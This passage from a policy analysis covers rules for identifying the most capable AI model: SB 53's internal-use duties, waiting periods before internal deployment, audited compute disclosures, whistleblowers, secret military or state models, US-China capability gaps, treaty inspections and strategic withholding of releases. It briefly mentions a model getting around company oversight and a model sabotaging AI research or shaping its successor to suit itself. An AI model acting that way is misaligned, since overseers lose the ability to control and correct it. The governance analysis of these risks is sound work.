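California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. It applies once a developer starts training a model above the compute threshold. Developers above the revenue threshold must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review those assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. About every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks.

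These summaries are of limited help in identifying the most capable model, because they describe risks and the law doesn't require a score or the date training ended. The more detailed report on each new model is due only when the developer "deploys" it, which in SB 53 means making it available to others. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, including those involving internal models, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger, but they have no incident to report if a capable model doesn't cause one.

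New York's similar RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report incidents. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say California will need to respond to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research.

The compute threshold may be the larger problem. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. Its best internal model would then be exempt from the duties in both states, including those on summaries. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic recommends, would cover most such models again for a while.

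### When a model starts to count

A rule that counts a model from the end of its training, whoever uses it, avoids the argument about markets, but it is hard to apply because training no longer has a clean end. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a run. Reinforcement learning continues for weeks or months after pretraining, and a company may use one checkpoint while it trains the next.

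Whether a model counts from its release or from its first internal use can change which developers have to comply with a rule. Suppose developer A starts internal use of a model that scores 166 in September and releases it in November. In October, the frontier is 160 if models count from release and 166 if they count from first internal use. If the rule covers developers within 8 points of the frontier, the threshold is 152 in the first case and 158 in the second, so developer B, at 155, has to comply only in the first.

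The best start date for a model seems to be its first internal use for anything beyond testing. That is when it begins to affect the outside world and the company's own research, and such use leaves traces in access records and staff accounts. The end of pretraining is easier to date, but the model may then be far from its full ability. If the start date depended on "final" weights, a company could delay it by never calling any weights final.

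### Waiting periods

Some proposals go beyond counting internal models and would restrict their use for a fixed time. Amodei's five principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement." Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little human involvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal as requiring a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Amodei compares this wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

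Anthropic also announced on 30 November that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. This delays the model's creation, whereas a waiting period delays only the use of a model that already exists and can be tested. If regulators required developers to give evaluators access during the waiting period, evaluators could measure the capability frontier before the model had sped up any work.

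Anna Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has worked out the most detailed version. It relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The steps are:

1. The developer regularly saves checkpoints during training and sends an auditor the hash of each one.
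2. The auditor records the date. For the next *X* days, the developer may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. It may also go on training it.
3. After *X* days, it may use that exact checkpoint for other work. A version with further training has a new hash and needs its own wait.

Wang would start *X* at 10 days and perhaps raise it to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those that arise when many copies of a model work together. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and the body that sets the rules would later confirm or revoke the permission.

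The rule covers a whole family of checkpoints as soon as any one of them is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its waiting period. It applies only above an absolute minimum level of capability, so that it doesn't cover harmless models. A developer that wrongly claims its family isn't covered faces a penalty.

This is a frontier-relative rule with an unusually convenient reference set. If "the last model" means the developer's own, as the design suggests, the set contains only one model. The developer and its auditor both know that model, so the result doesn't depend on anything rivals keep secret.

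Suppose that A's last model to finish its wait scored 160, and that "substantially" means at least 5 points. A new checkpoint scores 164 in March, so the family isn't covered yet. Another scores 166 in April, which brings the family under the rule. If A files that checkpoint's hash on 10 April and *X* is 60, it can start using the checkpoint on 9 June. A can't avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, because the 164 model never completed a wait and so doesn't replace 160 as the baseline.

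Wang considered a stricter rule under which the developer couldn't train the next checkpoint until the wait was over. She rejected it because developers would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better training methods would pile up unused and later produce a sudden jump.

A hash proves that the model in use is the one the developer filed, but not that the developer filed every model or that the tests during the wait brought out the model's full ability. Tests that understate ability are a serious problem for the April checkpoint, because whether it is covered at all depends on a score that A measures first.

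The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a much longer gap. Its best guess in *How to pace the US frontier* is that companies should do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

| Proposal | What the company may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for legislation | use a new frontier model for AI research | 60 to 90 days after training |
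| Anthropic's own commitment | the same | 14 days |
| Wang | use a covered checkpoint for anything but safety testing | 10 days after filing the hash, perhaps rising to 90 |
| AI Futures Project | use a model for AI research | nine months after training |

With a nine-month lag, customers would probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, the reverse of the usual order. The group sees that as an advantage because the public would have time to react. The lag would also delay any attempt by a model to sabotage AI research or shape its successor to suit itself. Auditors would have to judge whether a task counts as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

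### What a 60-day wait would achieve

Gould and Bostock put Amodei's proposal into the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

The most important assumption is that research continues during the wait, using the best model that has already finished its own wait, and that this model is only slightly worse. Anthropic's own figures make this plausible. If its September model had completed a 60-day wait by the end of November, its researchers would have had a model that scored 181.8 instead of 186.3.

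A simple calculation, separate from the simulation, shows how little time a company loses by waiting 60 days to use a new model. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and 1.7 times as fast with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, the company does research that would take 90 days without AI. With the new model, the same research would have taken 53 days, so the company loses one week. Later, if the old model triples the speed and the new one multiplies it by six, the same wait loses 30 days. Each loss also delays the next model, so over many models the total delay can exceed 60 days, even though each wait loses well under 60.

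The figure of 1.7 is an actual estimate, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) derived in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* from METR's assessment of Anthropic. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A waiting period would have less effect if progress were slower, because successive models would differ less in research ability. The AI Futures Project regards this as a merit of its own proposed lag, which would have the most effect in the most dangerous scenarios and little downside if progress turns out to be slow.

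Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Their results also imply diminishing returns, with the 14-day wait producing 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting and the 60-day wait producing 2.1. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

Limits on computing power might do more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that the takeoff would come a year later if, starting in January 2027, companies could spend only 15 percent of their computing power on making AI more capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Romeo Dean, posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) finds such caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better. Lifland would ideally combine them, because a cap slows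 progress at once, while a lag has more effect later.

A 14-day wait therefore does little to slow a company down and is more useful as time to evaluate the model. METR had ten business days, or 14 calendar days, to review Claude Mythos 5.1, so even Anthropic's wait is long enough for a similar review if evaluators get access on the first day.

### Looking for undeclared models in the computing records

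All these rules fail if a company doesn't declare its best model. A large model is hard to hide completely, because the company has to pay for the computing power to train and run it. The AI Futures Project proposes verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports on how a company used its chips, checked by an outside auditor.

Dean and Larsen (2026) explain on the proposal's website that the company would log every job that runs on its chips. For research jobs, the log would record who started the job, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data. For internal use of a model, it would record the model's name, the account, the amount of text, and any AI research jobs the model launched. The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, separate research that makes AI more capable from all other jobs, and estimate how much capacity stood idle.

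A report every two weeks would give the total computing power devoted to each use. In the example on the site, 64 percent goes to making AI more capable and 19 percent to serving customers. The report would also list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements have consequences, first in the frameworks that SB 53 requires and later in financial filings.

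If the aim is to slow research down, the hardest part is sorting the jobs correctly. For finding hidden models, a complete log matters more. An auditor who found thousands of hours of internal use under an undeclared model name could ask the company about that model. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's work into checking that the visible chips do what the company claims and checking that there are no other chips. He argues that nobody could verify a waiting period without both checks. The auditor would also have to make sure that the company wasn't doing its restricted research through a model it sells to the public, or through a rival's model.

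Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against a company determined to cheat. They think that with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even against such a company. That figure is an estimate for a system nobody has built, and they have little confidence in any single detail of the plan. Their biggest worries include computing power missing from the company's records and mislabeled research.

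An error of 6 percent would be small enough to enforce a cap on research, but large enough to hide a secret training run. If a company has a million chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the 6 percent is a share of its total computing power, the error equals 60,000 chips, which could complete 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that, so the error could conceal the training of a leading model. Heavy use of the model would be harder to conceal than its training, because it needs computing power every day and involves far more people.

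Anthropic already reports how it allocates its computing power, as part of measuring its own pace of development. It plans to let embedded evaluators monitor these figures, but no other check on them exists yet. METR had planned to examine the split between capabilities and safety in its autumn assessment, but Anthropic dropped that part.

### Employees as a source

Hundreds of people may know about a model that is widely used inside a company. The AI Futures Project suggests that employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify a company's compute allocation if the penalties for lying were harsh, though it would prefer auditors with access to the company's systems. In interviews, inspectors can ask about models directly instead of waiting for somebody to come forward.

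SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An ordinary engineer who uses an undeclared model every day is outside this group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

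Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. But an employee at developer A who tells the AI Office about the secret 166 model has reported a breach only if the Act applies to that internal model, and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

The same difficulty arises in California, where no law requires a developer to declare that it has finished a model or to state how good the model is. A developer can therefore stay silent about a new leading model without committing a violation, and an employee who reveals the model without evidence of danger may simply have broken a confidentiality agreement. If developers had to declare finished models, concealing one would be a violation that an employee could report. To support a frontier-relative rule, whistleblower protection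 would also have to cover anyone who knows that the model exists, including engineers with no opinion about its risks.

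## Military, classified and foreign systems

A company that hides a model still has to deal with disclosure laws, auditors and its own staff. Armies and intelligence agencies, however, are largely exempt from AI laws, and regulators cannot test a model that a foreign government keeps in its own country. The reference set therefore omits these systems, even if they are better than everything in it.

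### What the exclusions cover

*Article 2* of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Private contractors get the same exemption as ministries. *Recital 24* justifies this partly by the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and partly by the public international law that already governs military action. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act. According to a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, national security is hard to tell apart from public security, and that difficulty and other laws are likely to limit the exemption.

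The military exclusion in the EU AI Act refers only to AI "systems", while the research exclusions in the same article refer to both systems and models. The Act's heaviest duties for advanced AI apply to models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to an army would still have those duties, unless it could rely on a separate sentence that protects member states' powers over national security.

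A military model exempt from the Act's duties could still count in the comparison, because the Act compares a model with "the most advanced" ones and doesn't require those to be regulated themselves. It could in theory raise the level that other models must reach to count as among the most advanced. But the Commission has no power to demand an army's test results, so in practice the military model would not affect the comparison.

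The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states, has a treaty on AI and human rights with similar gaps. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), countries need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. It does cover the non-exempt uses of systems that also have exempt ones, and exempt activities must still respect international human rights law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption". The treaty doesn't rank models, so its gaps matter less than the AI Act's for identifying the most capable one.

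American rules for national security AI have mostly governed how agencies use it. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, rewritten in 2023, requires senior officials to review many of these weapons before development and again before use. The framework accompanying the Biden administration's October 2024 national security memorandum banned some uses of AI and required agencies to inventory the riskiest ones. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on AI in federal agencies does not cover national security systems. None of these documents required agencies to report how capable their best models were. The classified review ordered in June 2026 measures capability, but only at hacking.

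### What governments may be holding

The best documented cases are military versions of commercial models. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. They refuse less often when handling classified material and are better at reading intelligence documents. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama. A military version shares its pretraining with the commercial model, so testing the commercial model gives a fair idea of the military version's general ability. The military version could still score much higher on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, simply because it refuses fewer questions.

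A company could also finish a leading model and supply it only to a government. There seems to be no confirmed public case of this, but it would be easy to do, since government testers in Britain and the United States already see some models before release. Such a model could raise the frontier by as much as the company's internal lead, which for Anthropic was about seven points in early December. The company would still have the training records and the scores.

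The third possibility is a model that a state trains itself. Some states do this openly. A government research centre in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025, but neither model was close to the best of its time. There is very little evidence about secret projects. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judged that large secret state-run facilities probably didn't exist yet, but warned that this might change once governments recognised what was at stake.

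### Whether to count a secret state model

Suppose a state agency has a secret model that scores 166. The four companies' best models score 160, 155, 150 and 145 as before, and the rule covers every company within 8 points of the frontier. The regulator could leave the secret model out when it calculates the frontier. It could have the agency declare the model's score to a body whose staff hold security clearances, and that body would then publish the cutoff score. Or the agency could certify only whether its best system is above or below certain scores.

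| Option | Line | Companies covered | What outsiders learn about the secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 152 | A and B | nothing |
| Declare it to a cleared body | 158 | A | its score, by adding the margin to the line |
| Certify "above 163, not above 168" | between 155 and 160 | A | its score to within five points |

Ignoring the secret model means developer B must undergo an audit it would otherwise escape. B has little reason to object, because the agency's model doesn't make B's any less dangerous. Ignoring the model is also the cautious choice under two other kinds of rule. One kind exempts models no better than those already available, and a classified model isn't available to the people who matter for that exemption. The other limits how far a company may go beyond the frontier, and counting the agency's model would let companies go six points further because of a system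 they have never seen.

The frontier estimate would be most accurate if agencies declared their models to a body with security clearance, which could run its own tests. But an agency would have to give outsiders access to its model, and it would probably refuse because the published frontier could reveal that the model exists. If the frontier score jumped from 152 to 158 in a month when no company had announced anything, foreign intelligence services would suspect a secret government model.

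Certification requires less disclosure. In the example, the agency would only have to say whether its model scores above 163, which would free B of the duty, and whether it scores above 168, which would free A. But the questions would change as companies' scores changed, and each answer would narrow the range of possible scores for the agency's model. Five well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to narrow a 32-point range to within one point. Nobody outside the agency could check the answers, and a state might want to look stronger or weaker than it is.

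It seems sensible to exclude state-trained models when setting the line but include those that companies build for governments, because the companies can declare them along with their other models. Models that agencies train themselves would still need safety reviews, but these would have to come from inside the government, because duties placed on companies are poorly suited to that purpose.

### The measured gap between American and Chinese models

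Foreign governments won't report their AI systems' capabilities to another country's regulator, so outsiders have to estimate them. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the government's AI testers, estimated that the best Chinese model they had tested by spring 2026 was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI's method resembles the one behind Epoch AI's index but is simpler. It uses results from single tasks instead of whole benchmarks, assumes that the odds of success rise with capability at the same rate on every task, and gives equal weight to each of five fields, from hacking to mathematics. CAISI scales the scores so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each give or take 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about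 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models showed roughly the same lag.

The results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported that its model matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI also found it close to GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, at 90 percent against 96. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race, but its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and private questions can't leak into a rival's training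 data.

Epoch AI reached a similar number using a different method. On its index, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models from any country lagged closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, in the first part of 2026. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, well above the 14 it found over a longer period, so the lag in months and the lag in points can move in opposite directions.

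Other sources report almost no gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7 percent. That percentage can't be converted into months. The six-point difference on GPQA-Diamond also looks small, but it is between models eight months apart.

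The Chinese company Moonshot AI caused the same confusion with Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, after it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building the visible part of websites. Days later, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a joint British and American test of its hacking ability. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Both results can be right because the tests measured different skills.

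EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3's successor caught up with an American closed model in 93 days but still trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points on a separate index.

### What the gap leaves out

All of these estimates compare released models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on chips it had rented, which was possible only because DeepSeek had published the weights. It couldn't have tested a model that DeepSeek had kept private.

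The gap that matters for the capability frontier is

*G* = *g* + *u* − *h*

where *g* is the gap between released models, *u* is how far the best unreleased American model is ahead of the best released one, and *h* is the same for China, all in months. CAISI's figure for *g* is eight. Anthropic's charts suggest that *u* is about three, at the company's own pace of progress. If China is hiding nothing, the true gap is then about 11 months. For China to be secretly level, it would need a model 11 months ahead of anything it has released.

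That would be a lot to hide, but there is no published estimate of *h*. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and posted the weights on 4 November. This shows that the company publishes quickly once it has announced a model, but not how long it had already been using it. A state project might never announce its model.

### What a compute advantage can prove

Computing power offers an indirect check on *h*, because chips are harder to hide than models. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a paper for the research group Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put 77 percent of capacity in the United States and 12 percent in China, or a little over six to one. Parrack puts the advantage of one leading American lab over its Chinese counterpart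 at about 3.5 to one, and guesses that this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good AI. He uses these figures to argue that the United States has room to slow down, but they don't rule out the possibility that China is hiding the world's best model.

Several things weaken that inference. If one side's research went 1.9 times as fast, it would do in a little over six months what took the other side a year, and this by itself would widen the gap by almost six months every year. Epoch AI's figures show no such steady widening since 2023. The compute advantage may have been smaller in earlier years, but copying probably also explains part of the difference. The AI Futures Project expects that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. If they do depend on copying,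 that is some evidence against a large hidden Chinese lead, because they would struggle to get far ahead of what they copy.

The comparison also assumes that Chinese developers stay separate. Parrack's American lab has 3.5 times the computing power of his Chinese lab. If the Chinese lab has a quarter of China's total, the American lab has the equivalent of about 88% of that total, and a national project that pooled all of China's chips would have slightly more than the American lab. Parrack lists pooling among the objections to his own argument, and it is a serious one because a secret state project might well pool chips.

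China's nine-to-one disadvantage in computing power does not rule out a single hidden model at or slightly above the frontier, mainly because training one model takes only a fraction of the computing power China has. About 30,000 advanced chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 14 weeks, and China has many more than that. The disadvantage does make it hard to experiment as widely or serve as many users, so a long hidden lead is unlikely.

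Stealing a model avoids the limit entirely. Parrack warns that the American lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights overnight. Theft is a mild problem for a frontier-relative rule, because a stolen copy scores the same as the original and leaves *F* unchanged, but it is a much worse problem for security.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies faced a similar question in the late 1950s and got it badly wrong for several years. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and two months later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. A year after the test, an official estimate concluded that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial ability to field 100 such missiles in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. In public debate, this estimate of what Soviet factories could do turned into a "missile gap" that the United States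 had to close, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

American U-2 spy planes had found very few launch sites. But they had photographed only part of the country, so Air Force officers could always argue that the missiles were somewhere else. In August 1960 an American satellite returned its first film from orbit, with pictures of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights had covered. The estimates still took another year to come down:

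| Date of estimate | Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100, with the Air Force arguing for about 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| What historians now think, for 1961 | four at one base, and a few more at a test range |

Even the June 1961 US estimate of Soviet long-range missiles, made with the help of some satellite pictures, was about ten times too high. The Air Force, which was asking for more missiles of its own, gave the highest number. The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union had built as many missiles as it could. Anyone who concludes from a country's chips that it must have a matching AI model is reasoning the same way.

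An error like this could leave a frontier-relative rule covering no one. Suppose officials wrongly believe that a rival state has a model at 170, and count it. With a margin of 8, the line rises to 162 and the rule covers none of the four companies, not even A. The belief would also give A an argument for going faster. Officials can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An underestimate, however, only leaves the line based on the known models.

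Satellite photographs settled the missile question because early Soviet missiles were huge and needed large launch pads near railways. Photographs can also reveal a data centre, but they can't show which model it is training or how good that model is.

### What a treaty could check

MIRI's draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, not to rank models. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Its inspection system would be useful for finding hidden leaders as well, because it starts from the chips:

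- Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared sites. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- It files a register of the chips with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and updates it at least every 90 days.
- It gives 14 days' notice before moving any, and can't write chips off as broken unless inspectors certify their destruction.
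- Inspectors watch the factories that make new chips. There are few of these, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones.
- At declared sites, inspectors, cameras and power meters show what the chips are doing, and inspectors can rerun a job to see whether the declared description was true.

The treaty body could also ask for copies of models from approved training runs above the lower threshold and test them directly. Anything outside the declared sites would be harder to assess.

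Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more pessimistic about spotting secret data centres and recommends tracking the chips themselves. Tracking chips requires good records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique identifier, so that inspectors could check that few are missing from the declared sites.

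These sizes make it hard to know where the frontier is. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, near the limit of what intelligence services could probably find, would complete 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months. The computing needed for a given ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone could find those. This is why their draft also bans research into more efficient training, but few governments would accept such a ban just to make a ranking more reliable.

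At military and other sites that are sensitive for national security, the draft treaty lets the treaty body use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Armies would probably block the treaty without this exception, but it also loosens the checks where a state would most naturally put a secret model. Scher and colleagues accept that different rules for different sites could look unfair, and insist that someone must still verify that no dangerous AI work is happening at these sites.

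If one country suspects another, it can ask for a challenge inspection. The suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors may visit each country up to 20 times a year. But an executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other, forbidding them to hide things from satellites, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers between them, and that perhaps a few hundred are critical, so a secret project would have to recruit from a group that intelligence services can watch.

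Twenty-four hours is too short to empty a large data centre, and the draft allows officials to search vehicles that leave. The model itself would be much easier to remove. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest published models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each.

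## Withholding or delaying a release to change rivals' obligations

A developer that keeps its best model secret distorts a frontier-relative rule even if it doesn't intend to. Because the developer also chooses the release date, it could distort the rule deliberately, either to escape duties itself or to impose them on competitors.

### How one release moves the line

Suppose again that the best models of developers A, B, C and D score 160, 155, 150 and 145, that the margin is 8, and that only released models count. If all four are released, the line is 152 and the rule covers A and B.

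A now decides to reserve its 160 model for its own staff and keep selling an older one that scores 148. B's 155 becomes the frontier, and the line falls to 147. The rule now covers C, whose model hasn't changed, but doesn't cover A's best model. A still has duties for its old model, which is one point above the new line. If the old model scored 146, A would have no duties, even though it has the best model of the four.

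A can also help a rival, B. If A releases a model at 170, the line rises to 162 and B no longer has to comply.

| A's choice | Frontier | Line | Models the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the 160 model | 160 | 152 | A's and B's |
| Withhold it and keep selling the 148 model | 155 | 147 | A's old model, B's and C's |
| Release a model at 170 | 170 | 162 | A's |

A developer that withholds a model can lower the frontier only to the next-best released score. The drop is five points here, but the top two models in Epoch AI's September data were less than a point apart.

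### Exemptions and open-weight releases

Some rules exempt any model that is no better than what is already available. To escape duties under such a rule, A needs strong models to be released, preferably by other companies, rather than kept secret.

Suppose the exemption counts online services and compares each model with the best one from another developer. While A sells its 160 model, B, C and D are exempt and A is not. If A takes the model off the market, B loses its exemption, because the best model from another developer is then C's, at 150. Withholding therefore still burdens a rival, but that rival is B instead of C. It does nothing for A, whose model is better than every rival's whether or not A sells it. A would qualify only if a competitor released a model at 160 or above. If B released one at exactly 160, the two most capable models would exempt each other.

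An open-weight release can loosen everyone's duties at once. Suppose a fifth developer, E, publishes the weights of a model that scores 165. Under the rule for models near the frontier, the line rises to 157 and B no longer has to comply. All four original developers, including A, would qualify for the exemption. The effect is permanent because E can't take the weights back. E loses most of the revenue it could have earned by charging for the model, but a company that makes its money from chips or advertising might accept that.

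Even without a law, a release can also affect rivals whose own policies contain clauses that depend on what competitors have built.

### When withholding pays

Withholding a model to exploit the rule pays A if

avoided duties + profit gained from rivals' added costs > lost sales + lost standing

Rivals' costs count only to the extent that A benefits from them. If C has to pay for an audit, A gains nothing unless C raises its prices, works more slowly or loses customers to A.

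The left side is small under invented but plausible numbers. Suppose A avoids duties that would cost it $10 million a quarter, C's new duties also cost $10 million, and A gains a fifth of that amount as extra profit. A's total gain is $12 million. If the 160 model would have earned $100 million a month, withholding it for the quarter costs A $300 million, not counting the customers, recruits and investors it may lose because B now tops the rankings.

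The result is different if the regulator measures the frontier on one known day each quarter. A then only has to withhold the model until the day after the measurement, and C has to comply for the next three months. If delay costs A $100 million a month, A gains from any delay shorter than about three and a half days. So A would not withhold a finished model for months, but it might well move a launch from 30 September to 2 October.

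Three things could make a longer delay worthwhile. The duties might be much heavier than an audit, for example if they stopped C from releasing its model at all. A might have too little computing power to serve many customers with the new model anyway. And A can keep using the model for its own research, so it loses sales but still gets some of the model's benefit.

### Raising rivals' costs and the ratchet effect

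Economists have studied both of A's motives. In 1983 Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs. This can work even if the firm's own costs rise, as long as the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does. One of their examples was a firm that encourages regulation because its competitors will find it harder to comply.

The other motive is the ratchet effect. In 1980 Martin Weitzman analysed planners who set next year's target from this year's output. Factory managers who beat the target get a harder one, so they have a reason to hold back. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole extended this in 1985 to planners who don't know how efficient a factory is. Because these planners can't promise to ignore what they learn from its output, an efficient factory may behave like an inefficient one.

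In most regulated industries, the leading firm has conflicting motives because releasing a better product leads the regulator to tighten the standard for everybody. The firm wants to hold the product back to keep its own future standard low, but it also wants to release it if its rivals would struggle more to meet the tighter standard.

A duty on models near the frontier removes this conflict. If A withholds its model, it escapes the duty on that model and also brings C under the rule. The leader therefore has more reason to hold back than under an ordinary performance standard, and the main deterrent is lost sales. The conflict returns if a rule requires developers to match the best safety practice, because a developer that reveals a better safeguard raises the standard for itself as well as its rivals.

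### Banks that shrink for one day

The closest precedent comes from banking, where regulators also judge firms relative to one another. Since the 2008 financial crisis, banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system have had to hold extra capital. Regulators give each bank a score that is roughly its share of global activity, averaged over 13 indicators. A bank that scores 1.3 percent must hold extra capital equal to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets. At a score of 2.3 percent the requirement rises to 1.5 percent, and it rises in further steps to 3.5 percent. Most of the data describe only the last day of the financial year.

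The ECB, the euro area's central bank, points out that a change at one bank also alters other banks' scores, because each score is a share of a total. Suppose for simplicity that derivatives were the only indicator, and that a bank holds €10 trillion of a world total of €440 trillion. Its score is 227 basis points. If other banks cut their holdings by a combined €10 trillion on 31 December, its score rises to 233 and its surcharge rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, even though its own holdings haven't changed. With €400 billion of risk-weighted assets, it would need another €2 billion of capital.

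Banks do shrink their books at year-end, a practice known as window dressing. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether the surcharge was a cause, using quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a threshold, which had the most to gain, with other banks, before and after regulators began phasing in the surcharge in 2016. The two groups behaved similarly before the phase-in, but afterwards the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more than the others did.

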